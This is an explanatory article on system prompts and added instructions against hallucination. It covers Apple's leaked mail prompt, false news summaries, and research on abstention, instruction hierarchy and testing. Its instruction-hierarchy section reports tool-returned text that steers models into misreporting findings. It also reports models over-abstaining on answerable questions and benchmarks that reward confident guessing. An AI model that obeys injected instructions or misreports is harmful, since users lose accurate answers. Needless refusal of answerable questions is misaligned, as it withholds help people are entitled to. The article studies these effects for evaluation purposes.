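# Prompt instructions added to reduce hallucination: what they change, when they fail, and the risks of hiding them

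## What systems add to a user's prompt, and what counts as hallucination

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The deployer, the company or developer that builds a product on the model, usually adds text to the user's question, such as directions about tone and length, documents to draw on, and sometimes a tidier wording of the question itself. Some of these directions are meant to stop the model from making things up, which engineers call hallucination. A well-known example is the sentence "Do not hallucinate," which was found in a test version of Apple's Mac operating system in the summer of 2024.

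### Apple's instruction and the false headlines

Apple released the first developer beta of macOS 15.1 on July 29, 2024, with early versions of its Apple Intelligence AI features. A Reddit user, devanxd2000, went through the system files and found a folder of what looked like prompts. In *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) copied out the one that became famous, from a file whose name ends in "MailReplyLongFormRewrite". The prompt tells the model to turn a short draft into an email reply of at most 50 words, and ends with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

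News sites disagreed about which feature used the prompt. MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* put the prompt under Writing Tools, while 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence prompts found in the Mac beta* assigned the line to Smart Reply, which drafts answers to email. The file name and the wording both fit a mail reply. A companion prompt, which MacRumors also printed, has the model pick out the questions in an incoming email and offer short answers for the user to choose from. The long prompt then has the model work the chosen answers into the draft. Apple wrote in the companion prompt that letting the recipient choose "will help reduce hallucination in drafting the response."

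Apple was trying two ways to stop the model from inventing facts. The choice of answers should help because it gets the missing facts from the person who has them. The closing line only tells the model not to make things up. heise online's *AI*, a German report on the files, mentioned commentators who doubted that a model could follow such an order, and 9to5Mac called the line optimistic, since a model has no reliable way to tell whether its output is true. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence-Related Instructions* warned that the files might be left over from development and have no part in what users see.

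Public criticism of Apple Intelligence was about a different feature, which condenses a stack of phone notifications into a single line. In December 2024, within days of its UK launch, the feature produced a line under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. It reported that the other two items in the notification, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate. It also reported that in November the feature had apparently summarized a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested".

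Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, after similar complaints about headlines from Sky News and the Washington Post (BBC, *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*). Apple restored them in a test version that July, now in italics and labeled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). Users who switched the feature on also saw a red warning that summarization "may change the meaning of original headlines" (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). About a month after the general release, 9to5Mac thought the summaries were working better than before, though Apple had explained little of what it changed.

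No source shows that Apple's instruction not to hallucinate was in the prompt used for the news summaries that contained hallucinations. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* printed a prompt for summarizing messages, which doesn't include that instruction. The prompt describes the model as an expert summarizer and instructs it to use clauses instead of full sentences, with a limit of ten words. This prompt also comes from a beta, and iPhones may have been using a different one by December.

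The episode therefore doesn't show whether the instruction works. The errors could test it only if the summaries were generated with it. Even then, a handful of widely shared mistakes would be little evidence, because nobody outside Apple knows how many summaries were right or how many would have been wrong without the instruction. In the Mangione case, outsiders could not even compare the summary with the BBC's original headline, because the headline's wording was unclear, according to heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence*.

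### From the keyboard to the model

An invented example shows where a system can add text to a user's prompt. A customer of Hollis Audio, a shop, types into its support chat, "can i send back the headphones i got in march, theyve started crackling". The shop's software rewords the question, searches the help pages with the new wording, pastes in the best match, and adds directions before and after. The model then receives the following, in this order:

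| Part | Text that reaches the model | Where it comes from | Can the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | You are the support assistant of Hollis Audio. Answer only from the help pages supplied. If they do not contain the answer, say so. | The deployer | No |
| Retrieved document | Returns: we accept unused items within 30 days of delivery. For faulty items, see Repairs. | The shop's help pages, by way of its search software | Only if the shop links to the page |
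| Rewritten question | What is the return period for headphones bought in March? | An automatic rewriting step | No |
| Appended text | Do not guess. Name the page you relied on. | The deployer | No |

The customer sees only the original message and the answer. If it is now June, the answer will probably be that the return period has ended. The model has followed every direction in the table, and the retrieved page supports what it wrote. But the rewriting removed the mention of crackling, so the customer gets the rule for unused goods and can't find out why.

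Each row of the table has counterparts in real products. A **system prompt** is text that a product's maker places before the conversation to direct the model. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for people who build apps on Apple's model, explains that the developer's instructions come before any other prompt and apply to the prompts that follow. Apple trained the model to obey these instructions over whatever the user types.

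A system prompt can have several layers, and a deployer may publish only some of them. Anthropic publishes the core prompt of its Claude models, but Willison reported in September 2026 that, according to Claude, live sessions add further sections after it on topics such as web search, citation and memory.

Retrieved documents supply facts that the model may lack. Apple advises developers not to rely on its on-device model for facts, because with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) it has limited knowledge of the world. When asked for ten popular bagel flavors, the model described the plain bagel as having a lot of toppings. Apple recommends that developers who need facts put verified information in the prompt. Retrieval automates this step by using search software to choose the information, so the result depends on the quality of the search.

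The same talk recommends combining the developer's own text with the user's input to lower risk, as in the last row of the table. A stricter but less flexible design has users choose from a list of ready-made prompts.

Rewriting is common in search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a user's query into one or more targeted queries, which it sends to outside search providers. This affects which pages come back. **Query rewriting** in the full sense, as at Hollis Audio, replaces the user's question, so the model answers wording the user never wrote.

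An **added instruction** is any direction to the model that the system supplies and the user did not write, wherever it appears. Examples include "Do not guess" and Apple's line about hallucination. A **hidden addition** is an added instruction or a rewrite that the deployer neither shows to the user nor mentions. Hollis Audio could keep its additions out of the chat window without hiding them by publishing its system prompt and telling customers that it rewords their questions. Apple's mail prompt was hidden even though it was on users' own disks, because someone had to search through system folders to find it.

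### Hallucination, abstention and refusal

A **hallucination** is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the supplied documents. Researchers have used both standards. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), early work on text generation compared the output with a source text, and many researchers compared it with facts about the world once large language models arrived.

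An answer can meet one standard and fail another. If the Hollis help page is out of date and the shop now allows 45 days, a model that answers "30 days" is faithful to its document but wrong. The model might also add that the headphones carry a two-year guarantee, which is true but doesn't appear on any page it received. An instruction to keep to the documents could prevent the remark about the guarantee, but it can't correct an outdated page. It may even make the 30-day error more likely by discouraging the model from using anything else it has learned.

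Summaries fail mostly by the document standard. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gave Apple's on-device model 900 ambiguous social scenarios to summarize, and the model invented an association in 15% of cases. Google's Gemma3-1B, about a third of the size, did so in 6%, so small size alone does not explain the result. Willison wrote in *10 posts tagged “apple-intelligence”* that, as far as he understood, Apple's notification summaries also came from its on-device model. However, the scenarios were not news alerts, and the test came more than a year after the false headlines.

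The words "presented as fact" also matter. Kim and colleagues argue that hallucination should mean only confident error, because "I am not sure" gives readers a reason to check that a flat assertion doesn't. Only 35% of text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. In the team's small survey of 24 first authors, 23 said that researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so.

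Whether a prompt appears to "reduce hallucination" depends partly on how the score treats "I don't know". If the score counts it as a wrong answer, a prompt that changes a hundred confident false answers to "I don't know" will show no improvement.

Kim and colleagues also divide hallucinations by whether changes such as added instructions can correct them. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, under several answering instructions and five settings for the randomness of its output. If any combination produced the right answer, they called the original error a *semantic illusion*, because the model could access the fact but had failed to. If every combination produced a confident wrong answer, they called the error a *confabulation* and assumed the fact was missing or inaccessible.

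In a re-evaluation of 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, the reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. One would expect roughly the same of a bare instruction, since "do not hallucinate" supplies no facts. The labels are rough because one correct answer among dozens of attempts is enough to make an error a semantic illusion, so a lucky guess can pass for knowledge. Testing more paraphrases can also move a question out of the confabulation group, but never into it. Still, about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as thirty, so someone checking a single product could feasibly run the test.

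**Abstention** means declining to give an answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or "the help pages do not cover this". A hedged guess, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 60 days", is different because it still gives the customer a number. Kim and colleagues, however, class both as expressed uncertainty.

A safety refusal can look the same to the user as an abstention, but it isn't caused by missing information. A customer who asks how to make the headphone battery catch fire should get no help, even if the model could answer correctly. In Apple's framework, guardrails handle part of this by checking the model's input and output and blocking harmful content. The app then receives an error, and its developer decides what to display. "Sorry, I can't help with that" may therefore mean that the model lacked the information or that a filter blocked the content. A tester who counts both as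 abstentions will wrongly attribute safety refusals to the instruction being tested.

Three questions apply to any added instruction. The first is whether it changes the model's behavior at all. Apple's beta files contain wording but no results, so it isn't publicly known whether "do not hallucinate" has any effect on mail replies. If behavior does change, the second question is whether the model states fewer falsehoods or only becomes shorter, vaguer or quicker to give up. The third is what harm comes from hiding the text. At Hollis Audio, the harm falls on a customer with broken headphones, who could have corrected the rewritten question in five seconds if the shop had displayed it. In the Mangione case, readers saw a false claim under the BBC's name, with only a small icon to show that a machine had written it, and people outside Apple still don't know what instruction the model had.

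## How an added instruction changes a model's answer

Adding a sentence such as "Do not guess" can change an answer because the model computes each word of its reply from all the text before it. How much the answer changes depends on how the developer trained the model to treat instructions and on the rest of the prompt.

### From an extra sentence to a different reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If *c* is the prompt and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

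p(w₁ … wₙ | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so one more sentence in it can shift every token of the reply.

Suppose a customer asks Hollis Audio, the invented shop, whether it repairs headphones bought abroad, and no help page covers the subject. Without an added instruction, the model may well start with "Yes", as helpful support replies often do. The instruction "If they do not contain the answer, say so" makes an opening such as "The help pages do not" more likely. Every later token depends on the opening, so after "Yes, we", the most likely continuation is a description of a repair service that may not exist.

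In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models. Before a model had written anything, they compared the score of its best token for starting an answer with the score of its best token for starting a phrase like "Don't know". This comparison correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B scored the answering token 3.25 higher, which makes it about 26 times as probable (e^3.25). An instruction would have had to reduce that lead by more than 3.25 to make the model abstain.

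Developers pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then train it to follow instructions, using examples of instructions carried out well and people's ratings of its replies. "Do not guess" works to the extent that this later training linked such wording to different behavior, and how strongly it did so varies between models. For *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that told models to answer only if they were more than a stated percentage sure. The prompt worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated percentage reached 80. The team then had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A deployer who tries one wording and sees no effect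 has therefore learned little about whether others would work.

### When the instruction and the user disagree

When a model says "I can't find that in our help pages", a customer may reply "just give me your best guess". The deployer then depends on the model to rank the customer's instruction against the deployer's own. Chat software labels each passage with a role. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of trust: system, developer, user, then the output of tools such as search. In OpenAI's version, called the chain of command, each instruction has an authority level, and the higher level prevails in a conflict.

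Developers have to train this ranking into the model, because a role label is only more text to the network. The training is hard, according to Guo and colleagues, because a model that breaks a rule may have ranked the sources wrongly or may be unable to follow the rule at all, and because a model may learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. Some models also have no separate system role. Gemma 3 27B's chat format, for example, joins the deployer's text to the user's turn, according to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

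*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations by putting rules in the system prompt and having the user's message push against them. The models followed the rules in 84.6% of cases on average, but compliance varied widely between models. It was 98.3% for GPT 5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. The rules most relevant to hallucination required models to report source material accurately and completely. Average compliance with these rules was 84.5%, but it was only 68.7% for those that required the model to keep particular details from a record.

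On direct requests to break a rule, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. The drop may only mean that models skipped the script, since McCauley and colleagues counted any reply without it as a failure, even if the reply followed the original rule.

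Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "respond in JSON" (a data format) and "respond in plain prose". Every model followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When there was a conflict, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96%. Llama's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads, predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the instructions and their style. On four of the conflicts, adding a suitable pattern to the activations raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Llama's tendency to follow the user instead of the system prompt therefore doesn't come from an inability to represent the conflict.

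Position matters as well as role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, changing where the instructions appeared but not their wording. When two instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the models followed the first in only 23% to 63%. Qwen models mostly followed a later instruction over an operator's policy at the start of the conversation, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly kept to the policy. If Hollis Audio's software appends "Do not guess" to the end of a customer's message, the model may well follow an earlier "give me your best guess" in that message instead.

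The gap between these figures and the 84.6% average probably has two causes. McCauley and colleagues included the large commercial models, which scored higher than the open ones. They also stated explicit rules in their system prompts, whereas Laddha and colleagues mostly used plain conflicting instructions, such as two ways of capitalizing a field name, and only role, label and position showed which one the model should follow.

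Documents can introduce instructions that unexpectedly conflict with the user's task. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, average compliance with the user's real task was 45.4% when text returned by a tool included an instruction to misreport the information the model had found. A shop that pastes web pages or customer reviews into its prompts takes on this risk, regardless of any accuracy instructions in its system prompt.

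Users will rarely learn that a conflict occurred. Laddha and colleagues searched the replies for words that flagged or hedged a conflict, and found them in at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one side. The tests mostly cover behavior that code can check, such as format and tool use, so they are an imperfect guide to instructions about hallucination. Every question is already a mild request for an answer, and when a model ignores "Do not guess", its reply looks like any other answer, whereas a reply in the wrong format is easier to notice.

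### Knowledge, confidence and choice

When a customer asks a model how long the guarantee on a pair of headphones lasts, three things determine the reply. The first is **knowledge**, meaning whether the right figure is in the model's parameters or in the text it received. The second is **confidence**, the model's internal estimate of how likely its figure is to be right. The third is the **choice** to state the figure or abstain. A model can have the right figure and still abstain, or it can assign very high confidence to a wrong figure and state it.

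Adding "Do not hallucinate" to a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't supply a missing fact. An instruction may still help the model recall a fact it already has, as rewording did for Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions. It may also bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, as asking models to think step by step did in earlier work cited by Kumaran and colleagues. But only telling a model not to guess gives it no new evidence and no extra steps in which to check itself, so this instruction reduces errors mainly by making the model abstain more often.

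Researchers can separate a model's choice to answer or abstain from its estimate of whether the answer is correct by supplying the estimate themselves. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), one prompt gives the probability that a proposed answer is correct and a scoring rule, then asks the model whether to give the answer or abstain. More often, researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to distinguish sharp eyesight from a readiness to say "I see it".

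Applied to hallucination, the method needs two rates. *H* is the share of questions on which the model abstains among those it would have answered wrongly. *F* is the same share among those it would have answered correctly, which is over-abstention. With *z* standing for the function that converts a share into a distance on the normal curve,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, discrimination (d′), is higher when the model's abstentions better pick out its errors. The second, the criterion, is lower when the model abstains more readily. Suppose a model abstains on 50% of the questions it would have answered wrongly and 16% of those it would have answered correctly, and an added instruction raises these rates to 84% and 50%. Far fewer errors now reach the user, but the user also loses a third of all the correct answers the model could have given. d′ stays at 1, while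 the criterion falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found roughly this pattern for a related decision, whether to refuse an unsafe request, in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They tested eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, on 13 models. The kind of prompt accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the criterion once the other factors were set aside, and for 8.0% of the variation in discrimination. Clearer prompts made models refuse more without reliably making them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. Prompts like "Answer only when the evidence supports it" gave slightly worse discrimination than prompts to answer directly (2.25 against 2.46).

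The result applies to hallucination only by analogy, because refusing a dangerous request is different from declining a question for lack of knowledge. A model might recognize a request for a weapon from its wording, but the wording of an obscure factual question doesn't show whether the model has the answer.

### Experiments on confidence and abstention

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied factual questions directly. They turned 1,000 items from SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions, into multiple choice with four options. They first had each model answer everything, and took its confidence from the probability it gave to the option it chose, after adjusting the scale on a separate set of questions. They then put the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining, and a prompt that said some questions might have no correct answer and that it was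 "better to be safe than sorry". In fact every question had a correct answer. The results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, were:

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, must answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% | 36.3% |
| Fifth option and a warning | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 30.9% |

Wrong answers fell by 229 and correct answers by 337. Wrong answers became much rarer mainly because the model answered less often. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful an error is, and the prompt gave the model no information about that.

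GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, when it had no way to abstain, predicted whether it would abstain in the second. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject or how easily a search could find relevant text. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B showed a similar pattern, though abstention rates across the four models ranged from 27% to 82%. The team left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions under the same prompt.

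To test whether confidence affects the decision to abstain, the researchers altered Gemma's activations. They took its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, using only questions the model had answered correctly. They then tested the resulting direction on 500 other questions, where the model abstained about 28% of the time without intervention. Adding the direction cut abstention to 7.0% at the strongest setting, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered changed much less, from 59.2% at the low-confidence end to 53.7% at the high-confidence end. The researchers estimated that 67% of the effect on abstention came from shifts in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule the model uses to decide, given its confidence, whether to answer.

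The 67% deserves some caution because of how the team measured confidence. They sorted questions into high and low confidence by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, and they used a shift in the same gap to measure confidence when estimating the 67%. A direction built from this sorting will include some plain tendency to abstain along with any confidence that the answer is right. The first-round measurements don't have this problem, because the model had no option to abstain when the team took them. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that confidence drives abstention, but the size of its share remains uncertain.

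A last experiment varied the threshold *T* in an instruction to answer if more than *T*% confident and otherwise choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. *T* ran from 0 to 100, and the model abstained more often at higher thresholds. First-round confidence and the stated threshold had effects of about equal size on GPT-4o (1.09 and 1.03 in standardized units). This fits the idea that the instruction changes the model's choice to answer or abstain but leaves its underlying confidence estimate largely unchanged.

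GPT-4o did not apply the number literally. With confidence *C* in percent, the fitted rule has the model equally likely to answer or abstain when

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold is 46%, although the instruction called for an answer at any threshold below 80%. At a stated threshold of 10%, the rule implies that the model would still decline about half of the questions on which it was about 60% sure. Kumaran and colleagues read this as a sign that GPT-4o treats errors as worse than needless abstentions. The prompt may have contributed, since an offer of expert advice makes abstaining attractive.

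A model can also be confident when it is wrong, and an instruction to abstain when unsure doesn't cover that case. In Gemma, the researchers found essentially no internal sign of correctness that predicted abstention beyond the model's measured confidence. The experiments required a bare number as the answer, with no reasoning beforehand, so models that reason at length before replying may behave differently.

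### The parts of a network that commit or abstain

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the model components behind the choice to answer or abstain, in models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their test questions came from three collections that mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that lacks the answer. The models leaned toward answering 27% of the time when no answer existed. Yet the gap between the answering and abstaining scores was usually smaller on these questions than on answerable ones, so the models had detected that something was missing, even though they often answered anyway.

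The researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and every feed-forward layer, the two kinds of component in these networks. They tuned the gates to widen the gap on answerable questions and narrow it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all gates open or all gates shut. The components whose gates resisted this push mattered to the choice between answering and abstaining, and they made up a median of 5.2% of the network. Those that favor answering are concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favor abstaining tend to come later, after the lean toward an answer has built up.

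Strengthening these components up to threefold moved the two kinds of error in opposite directions:

| Components strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that favor abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Those that favor answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

This is the same trade-off as in the GPT-4o table, here produced by changing components inside the network. Even a thousandfold boost to the abstaining components did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions, whereas a tenfold boost to the answering components nearly eliminated needless abstention. Unexpectedly, when the answering components were removed, the models answered more often and became much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The labels "answering" and "abstaining" are therefore too simple, since the answering components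 also carry much of the information about whether an answer exists.

The network already contained enough information to make better decisions about when to abstain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate classifier on the activity of these components and let it make that decision. The share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 points to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The classifier improved discrimination, which strengthening one group of components had not done, but it required access to the model's internals, which the writer of a system prompt doesn't have.

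The interventions changed the network, not the prompt, so it is only an inference that the instruction "Say so if you don't know" acts through the same components. The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty may show no internal sign that the answer is wrong.

### Why facts are missing, and what later training can change

Some gaps in a model's knowledge result from how pretraining works. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a pretrained model will state falsehoods even if its training text contains none. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

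The theorem uses the facts that appear only once in the training data to estimate how many facts are missing from that data. If many items in a sample appear only once, many more probably lie outside the sample, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Facts such as the capital of France appear many times, so few of their kind are missing, and models rarely get them wrong. People often retell the result as "models get facts wrong if they saw them only once", but the theorem doesn't imply that. A model could memorize every birthday in its training data and still meet the bound, because its errors would be on the birthdays missing from that data.

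The theorem sets a floor under the error rate. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *N*, and *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in its data. With a billion examples and *s* at 20%, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, leaving a lower bound of about 19% if δ is zero. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts almost 12 points, so the bound is useful only for large collections.

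The result depends on strong assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Each fact has one correct answer and one way of writing it, the training text is free of errors, and users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions don't hold, for instance when the text contains mistakes. The bound also doesn't rule out other causes of error. For example, models have often invented references to books and articles, even though published works usually appear in many places.

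The term δ explains why a pretrained model guesses when it could say "I don't know". Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, in which people mostly answer the question. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no factual errors, but it would match the text poorly, and δ would be large. Adding some admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already covers training text that includes them.

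Later training can break the match by teaching the model to abstain on birthdays it never saw, which raises δ and lowers the floor. Search tools can fetch the missing fact, but neither later training nor a sentence in a prompt can enable the model to work out an arbitrary birthday from other facts. An instruction to admit ignorance relies on whatever tendency to abstain the model learned in later training.

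Developers don't always do much to train models to say "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so developers who select models for high scores end up favoring guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

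A model's tendency to act rather than decline can also change between generations. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares two generations of DeepSeek models on tasks where an AI agent should sometimes decline to act. Discrimination was almost the same, at 1.27 and 1.32, but the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76, which means the newer model was more likely to act. An instruction that produced the right amount of caution in the older model could therefore produce too little in the newer one.

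## How to test whether an added instruction reduces hallucination

An instruction can reduce errors just by making the model answer less often, so a tester also has to count the correct answers the instruction suppresses. This requires finding out what the model would have answered each time it abstained.

### The two-stage test

The tester first chooses questions with known answers and uses the same ones throughout the comparison. For Hollis Audio, the invented shop, the best source is real customer messages, including some that no help page covers. The set also needs questions that the help pages do cover, because otherwise a model that declines everything would get a perfect score. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions that the model should always decline, and a second test that also has answerable questions. In the second test,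 an instruction alone cut hallucination to 0% on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable questions. That test had only 50 questions, and a model with a true error rate of nearly 6% could still produce 50 replies without an error.

*PhantomBench* (2026), a set of questions about concepts that don't exist, gives another reason to include answerable questions. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones.

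Next, the model answers every question with and without the instruction, while the model version, documents and all other settings stay the same. A person or a grading program marks each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.

The last step is to ask the model for its best guess wherever it abstained. Checking the guess shows whether the abstention prevented an error or withheld a correct answer. Questions that the help pages don't cover have no right guess, so the tester should report them separately.

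Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, ran this test on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions that leans toward obscure subjects. With no added instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered about 970 of every 1,000 questions, about 517 of them wrongly. With an instruction to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, it answered 290, about 64 of them wrongly. The best guesses show what happened to the other 710:

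| Per 1,000 questions, with the instruction | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 226 | 64 |
| Guesses withheld | 257 | 453 |

All the measures a tester needs come from these four numbers:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers shown ÷ all questions | 290 ÷ 1,000 = 29% |
| Error rate among answers | wrong answers shown ÷ all answers shown | 64 ÷ 290 = 22% |
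| Share of errors caught | wrong guesses withheld ÷ all wrong answers and guesses | 453 ÷ 517 = 88% |
| Share of correct answers kept | right answers shown ÷ all right answers and guesses | 226 ÷ 483 = 47% |
| *J* | share of errors caught + share of correct answers kept − 1 | 0.88 + 0.47 − 1 = 0.35 |

The instruction removed seven out of eight wrong answers, but it also suppressed more than half of the answers the model could have got right.

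The index *J*, or Youden's *J*, is the abstention rate on errors minus the abstention rate on correct answers, which is *H* − *F* in the notation of the previous section. It is 1 if the model withholds every error and no correct answer, and 0 if it abstains at the same rate on both.

*J* is an imperfect measure of how well a model picks out its errors because it also depends on how often the model abstains. A model that always or never abstains scores 0. With discrimination (d′) fixed at 1, *J* is 0.38 when the criterion is 0 but only 0.14 when the criterion is 1.5 and the model rarely abstains. Comparing *J* with and without an instruction can therefore suggest that the instruction helped the model pick out its errors when it only made the model more cautious. The tester should compare methods at equal coverage or also calculate d′.

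### I-CALM and its rivals

I-CALM adds three things to a prompt. The first is a request that the model state its confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1. The second is a scoring rule, similar to one proposed by Kalai and colleagues, that gives +1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". These points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model. The third is a system prompt with five principles: tell the truth, treat all topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for your words, and honor reason and clarity.

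Zong and colleagues compared I-CALM with the bare question and with the plain "I don't know" instruction. They also tested a confidence cutoff, in which the prompt asks for a confidence score and software then shows only the answers with the highest scores. For Llama, the only model whose token probabilities they could see, they also tested a cutoff based on those probabilities. They set each cutoff so that it showed as many answers as I-CALM did.

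| Model and method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Errors caught | Correct answers kept | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | | | | | |
| No instruction | 97.0% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.044 |
| "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| Confidence cutoff | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | | | | | |
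| No instruction | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
| "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.306 |
| Confidence cutoff | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.328 |
| I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.380 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| No instruction | 96.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 0.048 |
| "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| Confidence cutoff | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.275 |
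| Token-probability cutoff | 44.7% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 54.7% | 0.148 |
| I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 |

Llama with the plain instruction had the lowest error rate in the table, but it answered only about two questions in a thousand. Gemini answered 70% of the questions with the same instruction, so a deployer can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will suit another.

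I-CALM helped Llama most. At the same coverage as the confidence cutoff, it resulted in about 25 fewer wrong answers and 25 more right ones per 1,000 questions. On GPT-5 mini, the cutoff did better, with 182 wrong answers per 1,000 questions against 200 for I-CALM. A deployer who can run software on the model's replies might therefore omit the scoring rule and the principles on that model. I-CALM did bring GPT-5 mini's confidence scores closer to its actual accuracy, which matters if the product displays them.

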